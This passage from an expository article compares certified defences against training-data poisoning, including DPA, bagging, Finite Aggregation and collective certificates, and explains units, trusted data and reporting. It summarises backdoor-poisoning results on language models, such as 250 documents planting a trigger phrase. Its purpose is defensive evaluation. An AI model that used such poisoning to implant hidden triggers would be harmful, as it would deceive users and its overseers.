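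The pointwise figures from the two sources nearly agree, but the collective ones differ by up to three points. Group size probably explains much of the difference, since Ooi's results depend heavily on it. At a budget of 10, Ooi certified 46.3% with groups of one, 50.5% with groups of 100 and 54.3% with groups of 400. A collective result is hard to interpret without the group size and the solver's time limit.

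Group size can reverse a ranking. At a budget of 10, Finite Aggregation beat DPA pointwise by 48.2% to 46.3%, but DPA was ahead collectively by 54.3% to 52.9%. Finite Aggregation has 16 times as many classifiers, so Ooi's solver could handle groups of only 40 inputs, compared with 400 for DPA. The reversal reflects what the solver could prove in half an hour per group, and Finite Aggregation might still be better with groups of equal size.

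Ooi's best collective results came from averaging several networks on each part and adding a run-off, which certified 58.4% at a budget of 10. Rezaei and colleagues certified 47.6% pointwise at a radius of 20, but Ooi retrained the same version, with 32 networks per part, and got 27.6%. This suggests that the higher figure is not typical of the method.

Chen and colleagues often express the gap as a reduction in lost predictions, which can make it look larger. On a dataset of electricity prices with 20 classifiers and a budget of 1, the collective calculation reduced the possible losses by 40.1%, from 142 to 85 of 10,000 predictions, which is a difference of 0.57 percentage points.

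*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* reports similar gains in stability for language models. For Gemma2-2B, certifying prompts in batches of 100 instead of one at a time raised the share of first tokens certified against five poisoned examples from 45.2% to 54.4%. At nine poisoned examples, the collective share was slightly lower than the pointwise one, 9.4% against 9.6%. This can't happen when both methods use the same votes on the same prompts, so the two figures probably cover slightly different prompts, and gaps of a point or less mean little.

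The paper reports much larger gains in validity, the guarantee that an attacker cannot induce a particular harmful output. For OLMo-1B at nine poisoned examples, the share of certified first tokens rose from 54.8% to 99.0%. However, the printed program appears to have a condition reversed, so that the attacker can change only the classifiers that already vote for the harmful token. If the experiments used the program as printed, the collective validity figures are too high.

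### Which guarantee fits which attack

Chen and colleagues consider the collective question more practical, because a poisoned training set affects every prediction at once. Ooi says pointwise analysis overestimates the attacker. That is true when the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, for example by letting spam through a filter. An operator who wants to know how many of a day's 10,000 decisions could be wrong should use a collective certificate for those decisions.

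The pointwise result is the right measure when an attacker cares about only one loan application. In the toy case, such an attacker can overturn whichever of the three predictions they choose, so the pointwise result of 0% is correct. Knowing that one of the three decisions must stay unchanged would not help an applicant. The pointwise result is also appropriate when different attackers might each poison a separate copy of the model for their own target.

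Conversations with a chatbot may call for a collective certificate. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* gives the example of a user who receives dangerous advice about mixing chemicals and asks, "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the model repeats the advice, so the attacker has to control both answers. A collective certificate can rule this out even if the attacker could change either answer alone. But the certificate has to cover the prompts the model would receive, and in a real conversation the second prompt includes the first answer, which the attacker may have changed. The experiments used batches of separate prompts, so they did not test this dependence.

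Both kinds of certificate start from a particular list of test inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues instead bound the average loss over the distribution from which future inputs come. If the attacker adds poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the clean data, the researchers calculate, for any candidate model θ,

> *U*(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × the largest loss of θ on any point that passes the outlier filter.

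The defender trains by minimising the total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other model θ on the same data, which is at most *U*(θ). Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is also at most *U*(θ). The algorithm searches for the θ with the smallest bound by repeatedly finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to it. The points it finds form an attack, and the difference between the bound and the damage from that attack shows how loose the bound could be.

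The researchers assume that the training and test data are similar and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data. On 1,800 images of dogs and fish, with a filter based on the true class centres, they certified a test error of at most 10% after an attacker had added 30% poisoned data. The strongest attack they tried produced an error of 4%. On film reviews, where tens of thousands of distinct words give an attacker more ways to get past the filter, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

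This method takes a budget and returns a bound on the loss. Running it at several budgets would show the largest budget at which the bound stays below, say, 10%, but that budget would apply to the whole population and would not be a radius for any one input. The calculation also requires clean data, which a deployed system may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore intend it for judging defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean.

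## Comparing two published results

On MNIST, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has a published median certified robustness of 509, and bagging has a published certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples. A reader who wants to know which defence is stronger can work through these steps:

1. Find the unit of each radius and the kind of guarantee: which changes the attacker may make, whether the certificate is pointwise or collective, and whether it is certain or only highly probable.
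2. Convert one radius into the unit of the other. If no safe conversion exists, don't rank the results.
3. Check whether the two experiments match in trusted data, base learner, accuracy without poisoning, test inputs, confidence level and computing cost.
4. Compare certified accuracy at every budget that both papers cover.
5. Limit the conclusion to the threat model, dataset and budgets that the comparison covered.

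The same term can refer to different guarantees in different papers. In their paper on Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues use "certified fraction" for what most papers call certified accuracy, and reserve "certified accuracy" for the collective guarantee. For DPA with 50 parts on CIFAR-10 and a single insertion or deletion, they report a certified fraction of 67.85% and a certified accuracy of 68.79%.

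### DPA's 509 and bagging's 91.1%

Levine and Feizi got the 509 from an ensemble trained on 3,000 parts of MNIST, and Jia and colleagues got the 91.1% from 1,000 classifiers trained on random subsamples of 100 images. Even if both budgets were in the same unit, two equally strong defences could have produced these figures, because a single certified-accuracy curve could fall from 91.1% at a budget of 100 to 50% at 509.

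The units also differ. A modification counts as two in DPA's symmetric difference but as one in bagging's edit count, so DPA's 509 covers 254 modifications. Comparing the defences against 100 modifications requires DPA's certified accuracy at a symmetric difference of 200. For the 3,000-part ensemble, the summary figures show only that this value is between about 50% and the ensemble's accuracy without poisoning, 93.36%.

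Wang and colleagues give the value for a DPA ensemble with 1,200 parts, which certified 92.11% of test images at a symmetric difference of 100 and 86.45% at 200. With those two points, the comparison depends on the attack:

| The attacker makes | DPA, 1,200 parts | Bagging, subsamples of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 modifications | 86.45% | 91.1% |
| 100 label flips | 92.11% | 91.1% |
| 100 insertions | 92.11% | at least 91.1% |
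| 100 deletions | 92.11% | at least 91.1% |

DPA does better against label flips than against other modifications because each flip can change only one vote. Bagging's figures for insertions and deletions are lower bounds because the 91.1% covers any mix of 100 changes. At these settings, bagging needs a vote gap of 0.307 to withstand 100 modifications, but only 0.181 for 100 insertions alone and 0.154 for 100 deletions alone. Its certified accuracy against insertions alone or deletions alone could therefore be higher than DPA's.

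Bagging does better than DPA against modifications largely because each of its classifiers trains on more data. To certify 100 modifications, DPA with 1,200 parts needs a vote gap of 0.333, about the same as bagging, but its classifiers each train on 50 images, compared with 100 for bagging. With 100 images per part, DPA would have only 600 parts and would need a gap of 0.667. Sampling error reduces bagging's advantage. If only two classes receive votes, the winning class needs about 740 of bagging's 1,000 votes to certify 100 modifications, an observed gap of 0.48.

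DPA's guarantee is also certain, while bagging's may fail with probability up to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues point out that an online service may receive unlimited inputs, so the chance of at least one error keeps growing.

On MNIST, this bagging ensemble certified 91.1% of images against 100 arbitrary modifications, while this DPA ensemble certified 86.45%. The difference does not show that bagging is the better method, because the ensembles also differed in network design and training recipe.

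Published comparisons sometimes skip these steps. Levine and Feizi say in a footnote that bagging's median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than theirs, but they don't mention that the units differ. If bagging's median on MNIST were 300, for example, it would be smaller than DPA's 509 but would cover more modifications, since DPA's median covers only 254.

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 by considering insertions, which count as one unit in both measures. DPA certified more than 46% of test images at 10 insertions and about 34% at 20, while the random-sampling methods certified less than 40% and less than 25%. However, the random-sampling certificates also covered modifications. Bagging with subsamples of 500 needs a vote gap of 0.190 when modifications are covered, but 0.105 for 10 insertions alone, so insertion-only formulas might narrow or close the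 difference.

DPA's two figures also come from different ensembles, but that matters less because the 250-part ensemble behind the second figure does nearly as well as the other at 10 insertions. For 10 modifications, the relevant DPA figure is 34% at 20 insertions. The figure for random sampling is given only as "less than 40%", so the comparison doesn't show which method is ahead.

### Matching the learner and the cost

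A defence can look stronger because its base classifiers had better features. In an earlier evaluation on CIFAR-10, two nearest-neighbour defences tolerated many more poisoned examples than DPA, if low accuracy without poisoning was acceptable. These defences compared images using a fixed description of edges, while each of DPA's networks had to learn its features from its own part of the training data. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on the Lethal Dose Conjecture, gave DPA's base classifiers the same edge features and a similar nearest-neighbour rule. DPA's certified accuracy curve was then similar to those of the two defences, so their earlier lead had come from the features.

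Differences in training recipes can also affect the comparison. The paper credits its large gains for DPA to better data augmentation, but the improved classifiers were also trained with a lower learning rate, in batches of 16 instead of 128, and for 600 or 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. Augmentation may therefore account for only part of the gains.

Rezaei and colleagues were more careful about this when they tested their run-off vote. They knew that stronger augmentation would improve the results, but they trained their classifiers with the older recipe because the published results for Finite Aggregation had used it. They also tested DPA with *d* networks per part, to match Finite Aggregation's training compute. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 250 and *d* = 16.

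| Budget | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with run-off | DPA with 16 networks per part and run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.52% | 48.33% | 46.88% |
| 20 | 37.56% | 40.71% | 39.50% |
| 40 | 21.99% | 26.38% | 25.49% |
| 60 | 11.09% | 14.64% | 15.04% |

Finite Aggregation with a run-off is ahead up to a budget of 40 and slightly behind at 60, so which method looks better depends on which rows a paper reports.

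When two methods can't be compared using the same computing time and data, a paper should at least state how much each one uses. Based on the training times that Levine and Feizi report, the 1,200-part MNIST ensemble takes about 6.6 hours to train on one graphics processor, and the 3,000-part ensemble takes about 13.5 hours. Every prediction also requires running all the classifiers. Sosnin and colleagues write that voting defences may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

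### Fifty against zero on ones and sevens

Jia and colleagues compared bagging directly with three earlier defences, using 13,007 training and 2,163 test images of ones and sevens from MNIST. At a radius of 50 examples, bagging certified 96.95% of the test images and the earlier defences certified none. Part of this difference could come from converting units, because two of the three defences were not designed to measure poisoning in whole examples.

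The researchers took care to compare the methods under similar conditions. Each method used 1,000 classifiers and no data augmentation, and the researchers chose the noise and privacy settings so that all the methods had similar certified accuracy at a radius of zero. They used a small dataset because the earlier methods train every classifier on all the data.

The guarantee of Ma and colleagues' defence, which uses differential privacy, is already measured in changed examples, so its zero at 50 isn't caused by conversion. The guarantee covers one or two changed examples but ends before 50, so a comparison at 50 doesn't show that protection.

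The smoothing method of Wang, Cao and colleagues measures its radius in individual features and labels, so to cover 50 examples it would have to certify 50 × 785 = 39,250 changed entries. Jia and colleagues used noise that flipped each black-or-white pixel and each label with probability 0.3. With that noise, the Neyman–Pearson bound for 1,000 classifiers certifies fewer than ten changed entries even when the vote is unanimous, so the radius converted to whole examples is zero however the classifiers vote.

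Bagging is also ahead in the smoothing method's own unit, because its radius of 50 modifications covers any 50 changed entries in the training data. The conversion therefore doesn't explain bagging's lead. It only turned the smoothing method's small radius into zero. That zero is realistic, since an attacker who can replace an image can easily change more than ten pixels. To cover even one replaced image, the smoothing method would have to flip each pixel with a probability of about 0.48, which would leave little but random dots.

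Conversion matters much more for the third defence, by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Jia and colleagues did not run its original version, which covers only label flips, because they reasoned that extending it to features makes it the same as the smoothing method they had already tested. But Levine and Feizi note that the original version has published results on the same two digits for up to 2,000 label flips, with a best certified accuracy below 70% at that budget. Bagging with 1,000 classifiers and subsamples of 50 cannot certify more than 171 modifications of any kind. Against 1,000 label flips, the original version would therefore beat this bagging ensemble, even though the defence scored zero in the comparison.

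The case for converting the radii is that the bagging paper is about attackers who can modify, delete or insert whole examples. A defender facing such an attacker needs every radius measured in examples, and a certificate that covers only labels gives no guarantee if the images may change too. The zeros are correct for this attacker, but they don't show that the earlier defences have no value against the weaker attacks they were designed for.

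### What the certificate takes on trust

On the same ones and sevens, Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. They used a special version of SS-DPA, their defence against label flips, which assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

They first sorted the training images into two clusters by similarity, without using the labels. Each of the 13,007 base classifiers then received one labelled image. A classifier gives the test image the same label if both images are in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The vote therefore decides only which cluster to call "1" and which to call "7".

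The published radius implies that 12,456 training labels support the correct naming of the clusters and 551 support the reverse. If an attacker flips 5,952 labels, the correct naming still wins, by 6,504 votes to 6,503. Every test image depends on this same vote, so every image has the same radius. No method that decides by a majority of all the labels could withstand many more flips, because half of the labels is 6,503.

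The model learns almost everything about the digits from the trusted images. With the clusters already in place, a single correct label would be enough to reach 95.5% accuracy. For any certificate that relies on trusted data, it is therefore useful to check how accurate a model could be with only that data and perhaps a handful of labels. If that model would be nearly as accurate as the certified one, a large radius mainly shows that the untrusted data had little to add.

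SS-DPA's 5,952 counts only label flips, while bagging's 50 modifications can include changes to the images. SS-DPA's certificate does not cover even one altered image, because an attacker who alters images can move the clusters. The two methods can be compared against label flips alone. At 50 flips, bagging has slightly higher certified accuracy, 96.95% compared with 95.5% for SS-DPA. Bagging's certified accuracy falls to zero by 172 flips, while SS-DPA's stays at 95.5% up to 5,952.

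In their CIFAR-10 test with a network pretrained on ImageNet, Jia and colleagues used subsamples of 100 images instead of their usual 500. The smaller subsamples alone raise bagging's largest possible radius from 69 modifications to 345, and pretrained features make it practical to learn from so few images. The attacker may still replace CIFAR-10 images, which SS-DPA doesn't allow, but must not have tampered with ImageNet or the pretrained network.

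Chen and colleagues found that adding known-clean examples to every subsample raised certified accuracy at every radius, especially when the subsamples were small. They also tested a case in which only images of the digit 9 could be poisoned. One classifier separated 9s from the other digits, and a second, trained only on clean data, distinguished the digits 0 to 8. The second classifier was up to 99.1% accurate, and no attack within the threat model could affect it. The first was more than 95% accurate with subsamples of only 10 suspect images.

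This two-stage method beat ordinary training at every budget, but its radius counts only changes to nines. If 6,000 of 60,000 images are suspect and each subsample contains 10 suspect images, bagging's largest possible radius is 401 modifications, compared with 4,018 if all 60,000 images are suspect. Both limits are 6.7% of the suspect images.

### Counts and fractions

A radius can also be stated as a fraction of the training set, which can make a result look very different. DPA's median radius of 509 on MNIST is 0.85% of the training images, while its median of 9 on CIFAR-10 is 0.018%. Levine and Feizi point out that, relative to class size, their median of 20 on German traffic signs is much larger than their median of 9 on CIFAR-10. A class has about 900 images on average in the first dataset and 5,000 in the second, so the medians are 2.2% and 0.18% of a class.

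None of these figures accounts for how hard the task is. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues suggests a way to do so, because its limit of about *N*/*n* poisoned examples depends on *n*, the number of clean examples that the best learner needs. Formally, the conjecture is that an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce any learner's chance of a correct prediction to that of a random guess, using on average at most a constant times *N*/*n* insertions and deletions.

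One proved case of the conjecture shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs with unrelated labels, which a model can only memorise. The learner needs on the order of 100 examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input. In a training set of 60,000, each input appears about 600 times, and an attacker who changes those 600 copies controls what the model learns about it. The number of changes needed to attack is inversely related to the number of examples needed to learn, as the conjecture says.

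Nobody knows *n* for real image datasets, but DPA's results let us use the number of images given to each base classifier as a rough substitute. With this substitute, *N*/*n* is the number of parts. The table uses it for four published DPA medians.

| Dataset | Images per part | Accuracy of one base classifier | Median radius | Share of training set | Radius divided by number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
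| MNIST | 20 | 49.5% | 509 | 0.85% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 9 | 0.018% | 0.18 |
| MNIST | 50 | 77.0% | 448 | 0.75% | 0.37 |
| German traffic signs | 784 | 73.9% | 20 | 0.051% | 0.40 |

When the base classifiers are about equally accurate, the normalised radii nearly agree, although the counts differ by a factor of more than 20 in each pair. This suggests that the voting works about equally well on all three datasets and that the counts differ mainly because some tasks need more images. The comparison is rough, since *n* depends on the network and the training recipe. It also does not measure absolute safety, because an attacker who can insert 100 images exceeds the CIFAR-10 median but not the MNIST one.

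The conjecture concerns one test input at a time, so *N*/*n* suits pointwise radii better than collective ones. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, because one poisoned training set may not be able to affect every test input.

Backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues show that measuring poisoning as a fraction of the training data can mislead. They trained 72 language models from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters.

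Suppose a defence guaranteed safety if at most 0.001% of training tokens were poisoned. The guarantee would cover this attack on the largest model but not on the smallest, even though the attacker did the same thing in both cases. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents would cover both.

Other factors matter besides the number of poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same training batch, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. These experiments tested particular attacks on models without a certified defence, so they can show that a model is vulnerable but not how much poisoning it is certain to withstand.

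The results are compatible with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, under which a larger dataset can tolerate more poison, because the conjecture describes the best possible defence and ordinary training may fall far short of it. A partition defence would benefit from more data only if the number of parts could grow with the dataset. That is difficult for language models, because larger models also need more data. If every voting model had to be as capable as the 13-billion-parameter one, each would need about 260 billion tokens of its own, and the whole training set would be enough for only one.

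*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, still treats the number of poisoned examples as decisive, rather than their share of the dataset. It also cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That is around 40,000 images, far more than any count certified for whole images in the results above. A fraction describes the threat better when an attacker can poison more examples in a larger dataset, as may happen when someone buys up expired web addresses, while a count is better when the attacker can write only a certain number of documents. If a paper gives the count and the size of the training set, readers can calculate the fraction.

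### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a reader needs to compare two certified results. Its example is the 1,200-part DPA ensemble on MNIST, with the certified accuracies from Wang and colleagues and the training time from Levine and Feizi. A paper that also tests an attack should report the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, since that limits how far the robust radius can exceed the certified radius.

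| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes and their cost | insertions and deletions cost 1 each; a modification costs 2 |
| Meaning of a radius of *r* | the prediction stays the same after any attack of size *r* or less |
| Type of guarantee | pointwise; the test input is unaltered |
| Confidence | certain, with no failure probability |
| Trusted data | none |
| Training set | 60,000 images in ten classes |
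| Base learner | one Network-in-Network classifier per part, with about 50 images each |
| Largest radius the method can certify | 600 |
| Test inputs | all 10,000 test images, with wrong predictions counted as failures |
| Accuracy without poisoning | 95.75% |
| Certified accuracy at several budgets | 94.12% at 50, 92.11% at 100, 86.45% at 200, 77.12% at 300, 61.78% at 400 |
| Computing cost | about 6.6 hours of training on one graphics processor; 1,200 classifiers to run for each prediction |
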